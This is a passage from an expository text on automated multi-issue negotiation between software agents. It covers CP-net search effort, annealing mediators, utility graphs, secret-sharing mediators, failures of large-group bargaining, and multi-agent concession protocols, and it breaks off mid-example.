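The second phase also relies on cooperation. An agent gains nothing by listing an equally good outcome, and loses only some privacy. Incomparable outcomes require more cooperation, because an agent has to let the other agent replace the agreement with one that the first cannot judge to be better or worse.

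### How much searching the agents do

Li and colleagues tested POANCD on random pairs of agents with CP-nets. They kept the networks simple, with at most one chain of dependence from one issue to another and at most five issues directly affecting any one issue. For issues with two values they ran 1,000 negotiations at each size, and for issues with up to five values they ran 500. These are averages, with outcomes and comparisons counted per agent:

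| Values per issue | Issues | Outcomes considered | Comparisons | Rounds in phase one | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 15.8 | 45 | 17.7 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 20 | 31.2 | 86 | 34.3 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 50 | 77.7 | 207 | 84.3 | 6.6 |
| 2 | 100 | 155.1 | 411 | 168.1 | 30.0 |
| up to 5 | 5 | 8.6 | 70 | 12.2 | 0.8 |
| up to 5 | 10 | 16.1 | 126 | 22.9 | 9.8 |
| up to 5 | 15 | 22.7 | 170 | 32.8 | 151 |
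| up to 5 | 25 | 37.8 | 267 | 53.1 | 301 |

With 100 two-valued issues there are about 10<sup>30</sup> outcomes, and each agent looked at 155 of them. The work grew roughly in proportion to the number of issues. These figures measure only effort, not how often the agreements were Pareto-optimal or how much each agent liked them.

The time rose faster than the number of comparisons, averaging about 0.07 seconds per comparison with 100 two-valued issues but 1.1 seconds with 25 issues of up to five values. To prove from a CP-net that one outcome is better than another, an agent has to find a chain of changes from the worse to the better that alters one issue at a time and improves the outcome at every step. *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets* (Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues, 2014) proves that deciding whether such a chain exists is PSPACE-complete in general.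 Like Dunne and Chevaleyre's proof about one-item deals, this one builds on the difficulty of planning a sequence of steps.

The general case includes CP-nets with loops of dependence. Goldsmith and colleagues give the example of a diner whose preferred food depends on the wine (meat with red, fish with white) and whose preferred wine depends on the food in the same way. Networks without loops can be easier, and Li and colleagues describe POANCD for these.

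In phase one, agents could avoid most of this work. An agent only needs to order its leaves without contradicting its CP-net, and Boutilier and colleagues give a quick way to do this when the CP-net has no loops. To compare two outcomes, the agent looks at each issue where they differ but agree on everything that issue depends on, directly or indirectly. If one outcome has the better value on all of these issues, the agent puts it first. If each outcome is better on some of them, neither can be proved better, and the agent may use either order. Each comparison takes time proportional to the number of issues. In phase two, agents still need the slow comparisons because they have to know which outcomes are incomparable.

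### A case where the tree grows exponentially

The random tests don't show how large the tree can become. Suppose there are m issues, where m is even, and each issue can take the value 0 or 1. Agent 1 wants 1 on every issue, agent 2 wants 0, and each values an outcome by the number of issues that went its way. Suppose also that they break ties in mirrored ways, so that whenever agent 1 proposes a leaf, agent 2 proposes the leaf with all the 0s and 1s exchanged.

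An agent's best completion of a leaf is worth m minus the number of issues the agent has already lost there, so each agent always proposes an available leaf where it has lost the fewest issues. Because the agents mirror each other, when they agree on an outcome they also agree on its mirror image in the same round. Agent 1 loses at least m/2 issues in one of these two outcomes, so it must have proposed a complete outcome with at least m/2 losses.

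Agent 1 does this only after it has proposed every available leaf with fewer than m/2 losses. In the same round, agent 2 has reached the same point. A leaf that settles fewer than m/2 issues has fewer than m/2 losses for either agent, so both have proposed it and it has opened. Every branch of the tree must therefore be open down to that depth, which makes at least

$$1+2+4+\dots+2^{m/2-1}=2^{m/2}-1$$

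open nodes, counting the root.

| Issues | Open nodes, at least | Rounds, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,023 | 511 |
| 40 | 1,048,575 | 524,287 |
| 100 | about 1.1 × 10<sup>15</sup> | about 5.6 × 10<sup>14</sup> |

At most two leaves can open in one round, which determines the number of rounds. The preferences are additive. Every outcome has the same total value, m, so every outcome is Pareto-optimal. The agents could have reached an even split at once by taking turns to decide one issue each.

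The result is very different if the same agents describe their preferences with CP-nets. Each network would contain the agent's preferred value on each issue, but not how many losses on some issues make up for a win on another. An agent that has lost the second and third issues on one branch could not compare that branch with one where it has lost only the first, so it would be free to continue down its current branch. If the two agents choose the same branches, they can reach a complete outcome in about two rounds per issue, or 200 rounds for 100 issues. This probably explains much of the speed in the random tests, where the agents needed about 1.7 rounds per issue. Agents that can say exactly how they would trade off issues have more reasons to go back and try other branches.

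## What does a mediator add?

In the tree search, a neutral program could compare the agents' proposals and announce the matches. A mediator can also propose outcomes, ask both agents about them, and combine answers that the agents would not share with each other. In Sarabando and colleagues' terms, a mediator helps the parties reach a solution but cannot impose one, whereas an arbitrator decides for them.

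### Revising a single text

People who negotiate complicated agreements often work on a single text: a mediator drafts a complete agreement, the parties criticize it, and the mediator keeps revising it. *Negotiating Complex Contracts* (Klein, Faratin and colleagues, 2003) turned this method into a protocol for software agents. Two agents negotiate over a contract with 100 optional clauses, which allows about 10<sup>30</sup> outcomes. Each agent assigns a random number between −1 and 1 to every pair of clauses and values a contract by adding up the numbers for the pairs it contains, so every clause affects the value of every other.

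1. The mediator proposes a random outcome.
2. Each agent votes to accept or reject it.
3. If both accept, it becomes the current text. Otherwise, the mediator goes back to the last outcome that both accepted.
4. The mediator changes one randomly chosen issue in the current text and asks for new votes. This continues for a fixed number of proposals.

The simplest agents are hill-climbers, which accept a change only if it gives them more than the current text. When the issues are independent, hill-climbers reach 98% of the highest total value on average. When pairs of issues interact, they reach only 87%.

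They get stuck for the same reason as agents that make only small exchanges without money. In the four-item example, they would never leave the starting allocation.

### Accepting a loss now and then

Simulated annealing is a search method that takes its name from the slow cooling of metal. An agent that anneals accepts every improvement, and accepts a loss with probability

$$e^{-\text{loss}/T},$$

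where T is a "temperature" that falls during the talks. At a high temperature the agent accepts almost anything, and at a low one it behaves like a hill-climber.

In the four-item example, the agents can reach the full swap by moving one item at a time, and the giver loses 2 at each step. To leave the swap, the giver has to accept a loss of 9. At a temperature of 2, an agent accepts a loss of 2 with a probability of 37% and a loss of 9 with a probability of about 1%, so the agents are far more likely to enter the swap than to leave it.

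Klein and colleagues compared the two kinds of agent on the 100-clause contracts. In their results, the total value is a percentage of the highest total, and each agent's value is a percentage of the best that agent could get:

| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Total value | Agent 1's value | Agent 2's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hill-climber | hill-climber | 86% | 73% | 74% |
| hill-climber | annealer | 86% | 99% | 51% |
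| annealer | annealer | 98% | 84% | 84% |

Two annealers do best together, but each would gain by switching to hill-climbing. A hill-climber gets 99% instead of 84% if the other agent anneals, and about 73% instead of 51% if the other agent climbs. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because if both agents climb, each gets about 73% instead of the 84% they would get by annealing. An annealer does badly against a hill-climber because it accepts nearly every change early on, while the hill-climber accepts only changes that suit it.

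An annealer could watch the other agent's votes and switch to hill-climbing if the other rarely accepts a loss. But it takes several hundred proposals to tell a hill-climber from an annealer, and the agents settle 40% to 60% of the final total value in the first 100. Against a hill-climber, an agent with this strategy scored 340, compared with 180 for a steady annealer and 400 for another hill-climber. Starting at a low temperature removes the annealer's disadvantage, but the total is then barely higher than for two hill-climbers.

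### Moving the risk to the mediator

Klein and colleagues solved this problem by letting the mediator do the annealing. The agents can remain hill-climbers, while the mediator sometimes adopts a change that one or both of them rejected, and does so less often as the talks go on.

With plain votes, this worked much less well than having two annealers. The agents therefore say whether each vote is strong or weak. A strong accept counts 1, a weak accept 0, a weak reject −1 and a strong reject −2. The mediator adopts a change if the two votes add up to 0 or more, so a strong accept is enough to pass a change that the other agent weakly rejects. It adopts other changes only by chance.

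Here is one route through the four-item example, if an agent calls a vote strong when more than 5 is at stake:

| Change | Agent 1 then holds | Agent 1's vote | Agent 2's vote | Sum | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | w, x | | | | 8 |
| w to agent 2 | x | weak reject | weak accept | −1 | 7 |
| x to agent 2 | nothing | weak reject | strong accept | 0 | 14 |
| y to agent 1 | y | weak accept | weak reject | −1 | 13 |
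| z to agent 1 | y, z | strong accept | weak reject | 0 | 20 |

Only two of the four changes require the mediator to take a risk. Agent 1 has nothing halfway through, so each agent still needs the right to refuse the final text.

In the experiments, this mediator reached about 99% of the highest possible total value. Finer grades of vote did not improve the result. But the agents now had a reason to call every vote strong, since doing so lets an agent push through changes that the other only weakly rejects.

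Limiting the number of strong votes did not help. A low limit discards useful information, and a high limit lets an agent save its strong votes for the end and then move the text in its favor. Giving both agents the same number of wins over the whole negotiation was not enough either. A running limit did work. Under this limit, the number of times one agent has got its way over the other's objection may never exceed the other agent's number by more than three. The route in the table stays within this limit, since agent 2 gets its way twice and then agent 1 does.

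| Votes | No limit: total | No limit: agents 1 and 2 | Running limit: total | Running limit: agents 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both honest | 99% | 84%, 84% | 98% | 84%, 84% |
| agent 1 exaggerates | 93% | 93%, 66% | 92% | 78%, 81% |
| both exaggerate | 92% | 81%, 81% | 91% | 79%, 79% |

With the running limit, an agent does better by voting honestly whether or not the other agent exaggerates. Klein and colleagues explain this by comparing wins to tokens that both agents must spend at about the same rate. An honest agent spends them on changes that matter to it, while an exaggerator wastes some on small gains. The result held whether agents always exaggerated, did so at random or did so only near the end.

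This result comes from experiments, not a proof, and covers only lies about the strength of a vote. The preferences tested also made good agreements fairly easy to find. In *Protocols for Negotiating Complex Contracts* (2003), the same researchers report that a simple search by one agent, looking only for its own best outcome, came within about 3% of what a stronger method found. They expected interactions among three or more issues to make the search harder.

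Ordinary haggling, in which two agents started from their own favourite outcomes and moved towards each other, averaged 94% of optimal in contracts with interacting issues. The mediator did worse than this with hill-climbers and plain votes, so most of its benefit comes from the annealing and the extra information in the votes.

The agents have to trust that the mediator ignores their votes at random and not to favour one side. Klein and colleagues therefore also designed a version without a mediator:

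1. The agents agree on a starting temperature and on how fast it falls. Each receives two tokens.
2. One agent, picked at random, proposes changing one issue in a random starting text. The other votes on the change.
3. Dice that both agents can see decide whether the change goes through, with a probability that depends on the votes and the temperature.
4. An agent that gets its way over the other's objection pays the other a token. An agent without tokens cannot override the other.
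5. The agents swap roles and continue until neither can find an improvement to propose.

The version without a mediator also averaged 99% of the highest total. It needed about 200 exchanges, while the runs with the mediator used 2,500 proposals. The mediator changes issues at random, so at least one agent rejects many of its proposals, while an agent making its own proposals can choose the change that helps it most.

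### Bids on regions of outcomes

The single-text mediator learns about the agents' preferences only from their votes. *Multi-issue Negotiation Protocol for Agents* (Ito, Hattori and Klein, 2007) describes a protocol in which the agents first search their own preferences and then tell the mediator which parts of the outcome space they like. One of the paper's examples is a group of engineers designing a car, who cannot value the carburettor without knowing which engine the car will have.

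Each agent describes its preferences as a list of conditions with values, and an outcome is worth the sum of the conditions that it meets. In the four-item example, agent 1 has five conditions, one for each term of its value formula. The protocol has four steps:

1. Sample. Each agent picks a number of outcomes at random.
2. Adjust. From each of these, it uses simulated annealing on its own values to move to a better outcome nearby.
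3. Bid. If the result is worth more than a set threshold, the agent bids on the region of all outcomes that meet the same conditions, and states the value.
4. Combine. The mediator looks for one bid from each agent such that all the regions overlap. Among these combinations, it chooses the one with the highest sum of values.

Suppose agent 1 bids 10 on the region where it holds y and z, and agent 2 bids 10 on the region where it holds w and x. Each region contains four outcomes, and the only one they share is the full swap.

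However, agents that adjust their samples fully would not make these bids. Every additional item is worth something to agent 1, so it would adjust any sample towards holding all four. Agent 2 would do the same, so their bids would not overlap. The adjusting step suits design problems better, because an engineer may have many different favourite designs. To divide items, agents would also have to bid on outcomes well below their best.

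Ito and colleagues report that the protocol substantially outperformed existing methods when there were many outcomes and the issues interacted. The protocol needs much more computation as the number of agents grows, because the mediator may have to check every combination of bids. With 50 bids from each agent, there are 2,500 combinations for two agents, 6.25 million for four and more than 300 million for five.

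Adding issues causes a different problem, because the agents' samples then cover a smaller share of the outcomes. A valuable bid also usually meets many conditions and so covers a small region. In *A region-based multi-issue negotiation protocol for non-monotonic utility spaces*, Lopez-Carmona, Marsa-Maestre and colleagues (2011) describe earlier experiments in which the protocol's performance dropped drastically when each agent's values had many sharp peaks. They got better results when agents weighed a bid's value against its chance of overlapping with the others' bids. Fujita and colleagues (2010) describe a variant that uses representatives to reduce the computation, which lets it handle more agents but still not enough issues.

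Lopez-Carmona and colleagues also let two agents negotiate over regions without a mediator. One offers a region, and if the other accepts, they repeat this with smaller regions inside it until the region is small enough to count as a single deal. If they get stuck, they go back to larger regions. In their tests, the deals were close to Pareto-optimal and better than those of agents that offered whatever most resembled the other side's last offer. The tests used numerical issues, where nearby outcomes have similar values.

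### Utility graphs

A mediator can save much more work if it knows which issues affect one another. Robu and Klein represent these interactions as a utility graph, in which each issue is a point and a line connects two issues if an agent gains or loses something extra from their combination. A single link can also join three or more issues that interact. The mediator merges both agents' graphs and looks for the outcome with the highest total value. The agents can also pay each other, so an agent that does badly under that outcome can be compensated.

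In the four-item example, agent 1's bonus links y and z, and agent 2's bonus links w and x. No line runs between the two pairs, so the mediator can find the best allocation of each pair separately:

| Who gets the pair | Total value of w and x | Total value of y and z |
|---|---|---|
| agent 1 gets both | 4 | 10 |
| one each (two ways) | 3 | 3 |
| agent 2 gets both | 10 | 4 |

The mediator evaluates 4 + 4 = 8 possibilities instead of 16 and finds the full swap.

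Most graphs do not fall apart so neatly, but they may do so after the removal of a few issues, called the cut set. Suppose agent 1 also gains 5 from holding both x and y. The graph is now a chain, w–x–y–z. If the mediator fixes who gets x, then w no longer affects y and z, so it can settle them separately:

| x goes to | Value of x | Best choice for w | Best choice for y and z | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
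| agent 1 | 2 | agent 1, worth 2 | both to agent 1, worth 15 | 19 |
| agent 2 | 1 | agent 2, worth 9 | both to agent 1, worth 10 | 20 |

The swap is still best. For each of the two choices for x, the mediator checks two possibilities for w and four for y and z together, for a total of 12.

In general, if C is the cut set and G<sub>1</sub> to G<sub>k</sub> are the groups that remain, the number of evaluations is

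$$2^{|C|}\left(2^{|G_1|}+2^{|G_2|}+\dots+2^{|G_k|}\right).$$

If one issue connects two groups of ten, this method takes 2 × (1,024 + 1,024) = 4,096 evaluations instead of 2,097,152. With 100 issues in five groups of 20 and a cut set of six, it takes about 336 million instead of 10<sup>30</sup>. It always finds the best outcome, whereas an annealing mediator can miss it.

The mediator still has to find a good cut. Robu and Klein use hMETIS, a free program for dividing graphs into parts of similar size. The user has to choose the number of parts. With too few, the parts are too large to search, and with too many, the cut set becomes too large. For graphs with 1,000 issues, the best choice was about 40 parts of 25 issues each.

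### How the shape of the graph affects the work

Robu and Klein used three methods to generate graphs with 50 issues and 50 links, and counted the evaluations needed to find the best outcome. Checking every outcome would take about 10<sup>15</sup> evaluations.

| Type of graph | Pattern of links | Evaluations, on average | Issues in the cut set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale-free | a few issues have many links, most have one or two | 60,669 | 2–4 |
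| Small-world | mostly between neighbours, with a few long-distance links | 142,336 | 4–5 |
| Random | any two issues are equally likely to have a link | 806,912 | 8–10 |

Scale-free graphs are the easiest because they split into separate parts once the mediator fixes the few issues with many links. Robu and Klein expect such graphs to be common in practice because researchers have found the same pattern in web and e-commerce networks. But those networks connect people, pages and transactions, and a buyer's preferences over items need not have the same structure.

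The number of links between issues matters at least as much as the number of issues. In Klein and colleagues' 100-clause contracts, every clause interacts with every other, so no cut set can divide them, and the mediator has to use a search method such as annealing.

Robu and Klein completed negotiations for scale-free graphs with up to 200 issues. Their figures for 500, 1,000 and 2,000 issues are estimates from the formula. For graphs with up to 10,000 issues, they measured only the cut set, which contained about 2.5% of the issues, and concluded that such negotiations might be feasible. But 2.5% of 10,000 is 250, and a cut set of that size has more than 10<sup>75</sup> possible settings, which is far fewer than the number of possible outcomes but still impossible to search.

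The mediator would need to handle the cut set a few issues at a time, which can work if each group is connected to only a few issues in the cut set. Robu and Klein mention that a recursive procedure could reduce the work. If the graph has no loops, which is the best case, the mediator can start with the outermost issues and work inwards, checking four combinations per link. For 50 issues, that takes about 200 evaluations.

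### Asking for values or for comparisons

Robu and Klein's mediator can ask an agent either what an outcome is worth to it (a value query) or which of two outcomes it prefers (a comparison query). The agent can answer a comparison query without stating a number.

With value queries, the mediator adds up the agents' values and keeps one best choice per group for each setting of the cut set. With comparison queries, it has no values to add, so it must keep every choice that is Pareto-optimal within its group, combine choices from different groups, and ask more questions to eliminate the combinations that are not Pareto-optimal overall.

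In the four-item example, dividing the graph therefore rules out none of the 16 combinations. All four ways of allocating w and x are Pareto-optimal if the mediator looks only at that pair, and so are all four ways of allocating y and z. On scale-free graphs with 20 to 100 issues, Robu and Klein needed 4 to 5.5 times as many comparison queries as value queries. The answers to comparison queries lead to a set of Pareto-optimal outcomes, but the mediator cannot tell which of them has the highest total value.

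### What the mediator learns, and how an auction differs

In a combinatorial auction, bidders bid on bundles and the auctioneer works out the best allocation. According to Robu and Klein, the auctioneer asks for all the private values at the start and calculates the result in a single step, while a mediator asks questions in rounds and stops when it has found a good outcome. Klein and colleagues add that an auction requires participants to describe their values for far more outcomes than they could examine. In single-text mediation, they only have to compare one text with another. The bidding protocol is closer to an auction, although agents bid on only some regions.

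A mediator that uses value queries on a utility graph learns at least as much as an auctioneer. It checks every combination within every group and can reconstruct the agents' complete preferences from the answers. It could have learned them with far fewer questions. An agent with 50 issues and 50 linked pairs can describe its values completely with 100 numbers, and any k-additive preferences have a similarly short description when k is small. The 60,669 evaluations are therefore better understood as a measure of computation than of communication.

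The mediator also needs to know the graph before it asks anything. Suppose agent 2 doesn't mention its bonus for holding w and x together. Starting from what the agents own, the mediator would consider w and x one at a time, find that each is worth more to agent 1, and leave them with agent 1. It would still move y and z to agent 1 as a pair, and agent 2 would end up with nothing. Agent 2 therefore has a reason to reveal the link, but also to exaggerate the bonus, as in any procedure that maximizes reported values. Robu and Klein's algorithm assumes the answers are truthful.

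A mediator can also learn about preferences without asking. Sarabando and colleagues assume that negotiators start with offers they like and then concede, so the mediator can infer that a negotiator prefers its earlier offers to its later ones. It can also infer that a negotiator who accepts a compromise prefers it to all of the other side's previous offers.

For example, suppose a supplier scores each offer between 0 and 1 on price and on delivery, and values it at a weighted average of the two scores. It first offers a deal that scores 1 on price and 0.2 on delivery, and later settles for one that scores 0.6 and 0.8. Assuming the supplier prefers its first offer, the mediator concludes that price has a weight of at least 0.6. A deal that scores 0.8 and 0.6 must then be better for the supplier than the one it settled for. A deal that scores 0.9 and 0.3 is better only if the weight is above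 0.625, so the mediator can't be sure. The mediator suggests deals that it can infer are better for both sides. In its basic form, the method assumes additive values, and a negotiator that knows about it can choose its offers to mislead the mediator.

### Replacing the mediator with cryptography

Agents may be willing to let a program combine their values only if no one sees them. Secure multi-party computation is a set of cryptographic methods, including secret sharing, for calculating a result from private inputs without revealing them. To see how secret sharing works, suppose two servers have to add the agents' values for the full swap, 10 and 10, and all arithmetic wraps around at 101, like a clock with 101 hours. Agent 1 picks the random number 83 and sends it to one server. It sends 28 to the other, because 83 + 28 = 111, which wraps around to 10. Agent 2 splits its value into 45 and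 66 in the same way.

| | Share from agent 1 | Share from agent 2 | Sum, wrapped at 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server A | 83 | 45 | 27 |
| Server B | 28 | 66 | 94 |

Each server's numbers look random and reveal nothing on their own. The two servers' sums add up to 121, which wraps around to 20, the correct total.

Katsuhide Fujita, Takayuki Ito and Mark Klein used secret sharing to hide the agents' values in a negotiation where a mediator changes one issue at a time. Everyone could still see each proposed outcome and whether it replaced the previous one, which gives hints about the agents' preferences. Sakuma, Okuhara and Kawachi (2025), in *Scalability Evaluation of Secure Computations for Multi-Issue Negotiation*, hide these steps too and reveal only the final agreement and its total value. With just two agents, each can still work out the other's value for the agreement by subtracting its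 own from the total.

Their system replaces one mediator with three. One generates the proposals, and the other two hold the shares and do the secure calculations. If those two collude, they can recover all the private values, so the agents still have to trust them, but only not to collude.

The secrecy takes a lot of computing time and data exchange. On a laptop, a negotiation with 17 agents and at most 100 proposals took 10,659 seconds, almost three hours, compared with 677 seconds when only the individual values were hidden. With two agents, the main steps took about a minute. The 17-agent run exchanged 2.3 terabytes of data between processes on the same machine, which would take about five hours to send over a one-gigabit-per-second network. With many agents, most of the time went into generating random numbers secretly.

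Annealing is also harder to do in secret, because calculating the exact probability of accepting a loss is slow. Sakuma and colleagues instead accept any loss with a probability that depends only on the temperature. In the four-item example, the best route to the swap includes steps that lower the total by 1, and leaving the swap lowers it by 7. With exact annealing at a temperature of 1, the mediator would accept these changes with probabilities of 37% and 0.1%. With the simplified rule, it would be equally likely to accept either. The tests covered only additive values with a limit on how many issues the agents could include, so they don't show how well the method finds good outcomes when there are complements.

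Secure computation keeps agents' inputs private but doesn't make them truthful. *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (2007) distinguishes two traditions of research on replacing a trusted mediator. Cryptographers usually ask whether a calculation survives participants who try to sabotage it by any means. Game theorists assume that participants break the rules only when they gain by it, and ask whether agents who can only talk to each other can still reach an equilibrium that is possible with a mediator. Agents that negotiate over bundles need both kinds of protection. With secrecy alone, an agent could exaggerate its values to get a better deal, and nobody would see the false numbers.

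## What changes when three or more agents must agree?

Some good deals need three agents, such as a circular trade in which each agent passes its item to the next. Other negotiations involve more than two agents because each has a stake, as when five heirs divide a household's furniture. Adding a third agent makes negotiation harder in several ways, and some of the results for two agents no longer hold.

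### More outcomes, more vetoes and side deals

Each additional agent greatly increases the number of outcomes and can refuse any of them. Suppose each agent would accept a quarter of all outcomes, independently of the others. Two agents would then both accept a random outcome with probability 1/16, but five would all accept it with probability 1/1,024. Agents that move down their rankings in step may also have to go further to find an outcome they all share. With 16 outcomes, two agents are certain to share one by ninth place, but three may have to go down to 11th place and ten to 15th.

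The agents could require fewer acceptances. Compte and Jehiel (2004) studied bargaining over randomly generated offers, which ends once a set number of agents accept one. Requiring more acceptances makes the outcomes more efficient but slower to reach.

Finally, some of the agents can make a deal without the rest. Three agents can form four groups of two or more, and ten agents can form 1,013. Suppose three agents could gain 12 in total from a deal and divide it with money, while any two of them could gain 10 on their own. However they split the 12, some pair gets at most 8 between them and would gain more from a separate deal. If the rules forbid side deals, an agent with little to contribute can block a deal between the others and demand a share. Most protocols for several agents require everyone to agree. *MOPaC* (2022) describes one that requires only some of the agents to agree.

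### Why large groups can fail to agree

A buyer and a seller with private values lose part of the possible gains, but a large group can lose nearly all of them. In *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, Mailath and Postlewaite (1990) considered a yes-or-no decision that needs everyone's consent, such as whether to carry out a particular reallocation of items. Each agent's gain or loss is private and independent of the others'. They proved that, under mild conditions, the probability of an efficient "yes" goes to zero as the number of agents grows. This happens in one of their examples even though everyone knows that "yes" is the efficient answer.

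For example, suppose each agent gains 1 from a plan with probability 3/4 and loses 1 with probability 1/4, and the agents can pay each other. The gainers have to pay each loser 1 to make up for its loss. But a gainer can pretend to be a loser and, if the plan goes ahead, collect the payment on top of its own gain, for a total of 2. To keep gainers honest, the protocol has to leave each of them with at least as much as it could expect to get by lying.

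There are on average three gainers for every loser. Each loser in a plan that goes ahead therefore costs the group 1 in compensation and 6 in gains that the gainers must be allowed to keep. Since each gainer contributes only 1, the agents can afford the plan only if, on average over the cases where it goes ahead, at least seven agents gain for each one that loses. In a large group, about a quarter of the agents nearly always lose, so the plan rarely qualifies. These are the best results that any protocol can achieve if no agent expects to lose by taking part and no outsider adds money:

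| Agents | Probability that the plan raises the total value | Highest probability that the agents carry it out |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 74% | 63% |
| 8 | 89% | 47% |
| 16 | 97% | 27% |
| 32 | 99.8% | 10% |

Lehrer and Neeman (2000), in *The Scope of Anonymous Voluntary Bargaining Under Asymmetric Information*, explain that an agent's only risk in lying is that the lie may tip the decision to "no", and that this risk shrinks as the number of agents grows. They extend the result to agents whose values are correlated with their neighbours' values but reveal almost nothing about the group as a whole. For protocols that ignore agents' identities and work similarly in all large groups, in the limit either nothing changes or some agents have to accept a loss.

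The American oil industry appears to have had the same difficulty. Owners of neighbouring wells generally agreed that it was efficient to run each field as a single unit, but in 1975 as many as 60% of the fields in Oklahoma and 80% in Texas were still not fully run this way.

The result changes if agents' values are correlated. Pesendorfer (1998), in *Pollution Claim Settlements under Correlated Information*, gives the example of a polluting plant, where new scientific findings would change many people's views at once. A mediator could then compensate people with high costs only if everyone reports high costs. Someone with low costs thinks this very unlikely, so they have little to gain by pretending to have high costs. Large groups can reach the efficient decision this way, although the mediator's budget balances only on average and the payments are very large in the rare case that everyone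 reports high costs. Lehrer and Neeman think such correlation is less plausible, because public information gives people similar beliefs about the group whatever their own preferences are.

Small groups lose much less. In the table, four agents still carry out the plan in most of the cases where it is worthwhile.

### Taking turns or voting on every offer

The usual protocol for negotiation among several software agents is the Stacked Alternating Offers Protocol (SAOP), which Aydoğan and colleagues describe. The agents take turns in a fixed order. On its turn, an agent accepts the latest offer, replaces it with a new one, or leaves, which ends the talks for everybody. An offer becomes the agreement once all the other agents have accepted it consecutively. With two agents, this is the ordinary alternating offers protocol.

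Suppose agent 1 offers X and agent 2 replaces it with Y. Agents 3 and 1 then accept Y, and the talks end after four moves. Agent 3 never had to respond to X, so the other agents don't know whether it would have preferred X.

Aydoğan and colleagues also describe a variant in which every agent makes an offer and then all agents vote on each one. No agent can leave, so the talks continue until an offer gets every agent's vote or time runs out. With three agents, one round takes three offers and nine votes. Under SAOP, agents could make up to 12 offers in the same number of moves, but they would learn less about each offer.

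*Evaluating Multiparty Multilateral Turn-Taking Negotiation Protocols* (Festen, 2018) compared the two protocols using three agents from the 2015 negotiation competition. The agents negotiated 999 times under each protocol, over a problem with 655,360 outcomes and interacting issues, and always reached a deal. They needed an average of 762 offers with voting and 2,006 under the other protocol, although each offer with voting also took three votes.

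The deals were slightly better with voting, whether Festen compared the product, the sum or the lowest of the agents' values. For example, the average shortfall from the highest product fell from 0.118 to 0.115. But the significance tests appear to use the size of each difference and ignore its direction, so they would not show which protocol did better. The agents had also been written for SAOP. In other tests, Aydoğan and colleagues found SAOP did better when all the agents conceded readily and faced a time limit. Neither protocol is clearly better on this evidence.

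### What counts as a concession to several agents

Under the monotonic concession protocol for two agents, an agent concedes by making an offer that the other agent likes better. With several opponents, an offer can help one and hurt another. Here is an example with four agents and four possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
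| B | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| D | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Suppose agent 1 has proposed A and now proposes B. Agents 2 and 4 gain from the change, but agent 3 loses. Endriss lists seven possible definitions of a concession, and this move counts as a concession under some of them but not others. The only other change to the protocol is that the agents now reach agreement when one of them has made a proposal that every other agent likes at least as much as their own.

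| Type of concession | The new offer must | Is A to B a concession? | Do the talks always end? | Can the agents get stuck? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | be better for every other agent | no | yes | yes |
| Pareto | be better for at least one other agent and worse for none | no | yes | yes |
| Weak | be better for at least one other agent | yes | no | no |
| Utilitarian | raise the sum of the others' values | yes, from 6 to 7 | yes | no |
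| Egalitarian | raise the lowest of the others' values | no, it stays at 1 | yes | yes |
| Nash | raise the product of the others' values | yes, from 6 to 8 | yes | only if some values are 0 |
| Egocentric | be worse for the agent making it | yes, from 4 to 3 | yes | no |

With weak concessions, agent 1 could switch between A and B forever, because agent 3 gains each time agent 1 switches back. The other definitions prevent this, since an agent's successive concessions always move in one direction and there are finitely many outcomes.

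Agents are stuck if they have not agreed and none of them can make a concession of the required type, even if it wants to. Endriss first gave an example of this for Pareto concessions, then withdrew it in a correction and called it an open question whether agents can get stuck this way. The four outcomes above show that they can. Suppose each agent proposes its favourite. If agent 1 moves to B, agent 3 is worse off, and if it moves to C or D, agent 2 is worse off. Likewise, any change of proposal by one of the other three agents makes one of its opponents worse off. Strong concessions are impossible for the same reason.

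When preferences are private, the other agents may also be unable to check a concession. A false strong concession is easy to catch, because at least one agent will notice that it has not gained. Checking Pareto and weak concessions also requires agents to announce when they gain. No single agent can check a change in the sum, the lowest value or the product.

Only the egocentric definition lets an agent work out its own concessions without knowing anyone else's preferences, but the other agents cannot verify those concessions. An egocentric concession may also help no one, as the two-agent example with complements showed.

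Zeuthen's rule for who should concede next doesn't carry over well either. Endriss considers a version in which each agent measures its risk against the proposal it likes least. Suppose three agents make proposals with these values:

| Proposal | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1's | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Agent 2's | 8 | 10 | 5 |
| Agent 3's | 8 | 5 | 10 |

Agent 1 has a risk of 0.2 and the others have 0.5 each, so agent 1 has to concede, although its proposal is an obvious compromise. No concession by agent 1 changes the others' risk or raises its own, so the others never have to concede under the rule.

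Alternatively, the agent whose proposal has the lowest product of values could concede. With two agents, this rule leads to the deal with the highest product, but Endriss shows that three agents may accept a deal with a lower product. The simpler protocol, in which each agent proposes one deal and the deal with the highest product wins, still works for larger groups if the agents know each other's preferences.

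### MiCRO with more than one opponent

MiCRO, the strategy that makes a new offer only in reply to a new offer, avoids judging whether a concession helps anyone. It counts how many different offers each agent has made. With several opponents, it needs a rule for combining their counts. Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues considered three:

- Max: make a new offer if you have made no more than the opponent that has made the most.
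- Mean: make a new offer if you have made no more than your opponents' average.
- Min: make a new offer if you have made no more than the opponent that has made the fewest.

A stubborn agent can exploit Max. If two agents use it and a third keeps repeating its favourite outcome, the two keep responding to each other's new offers. They may eventually offer something that is excellent for the stubborn agent and poor for both of them.

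Mean has a similar weakness when one opponent concedes quickly. If that opponent has made nine different offers and the stubborn one has made only one, the average is five, so an agent using Mean will keep conceding until it has made six. Min prevents this because an agent using it never gets more than one offer ahead of the slowest opponent.

But agents that use Min can get stuck under SAOP. Suppose agent 2 has made one offer fewer than agents 1 and 3.

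1. Agent 1 is ahead of agent 2, so it repeats an old offer.
2. Agent 2 may now make a new offer, but it prefers agent 1's offer to the next one on its own list, so it accepts.
3. Agent 3 rejects the offer. It is also ahead of agent 2, so it repeats one of its own old offers.

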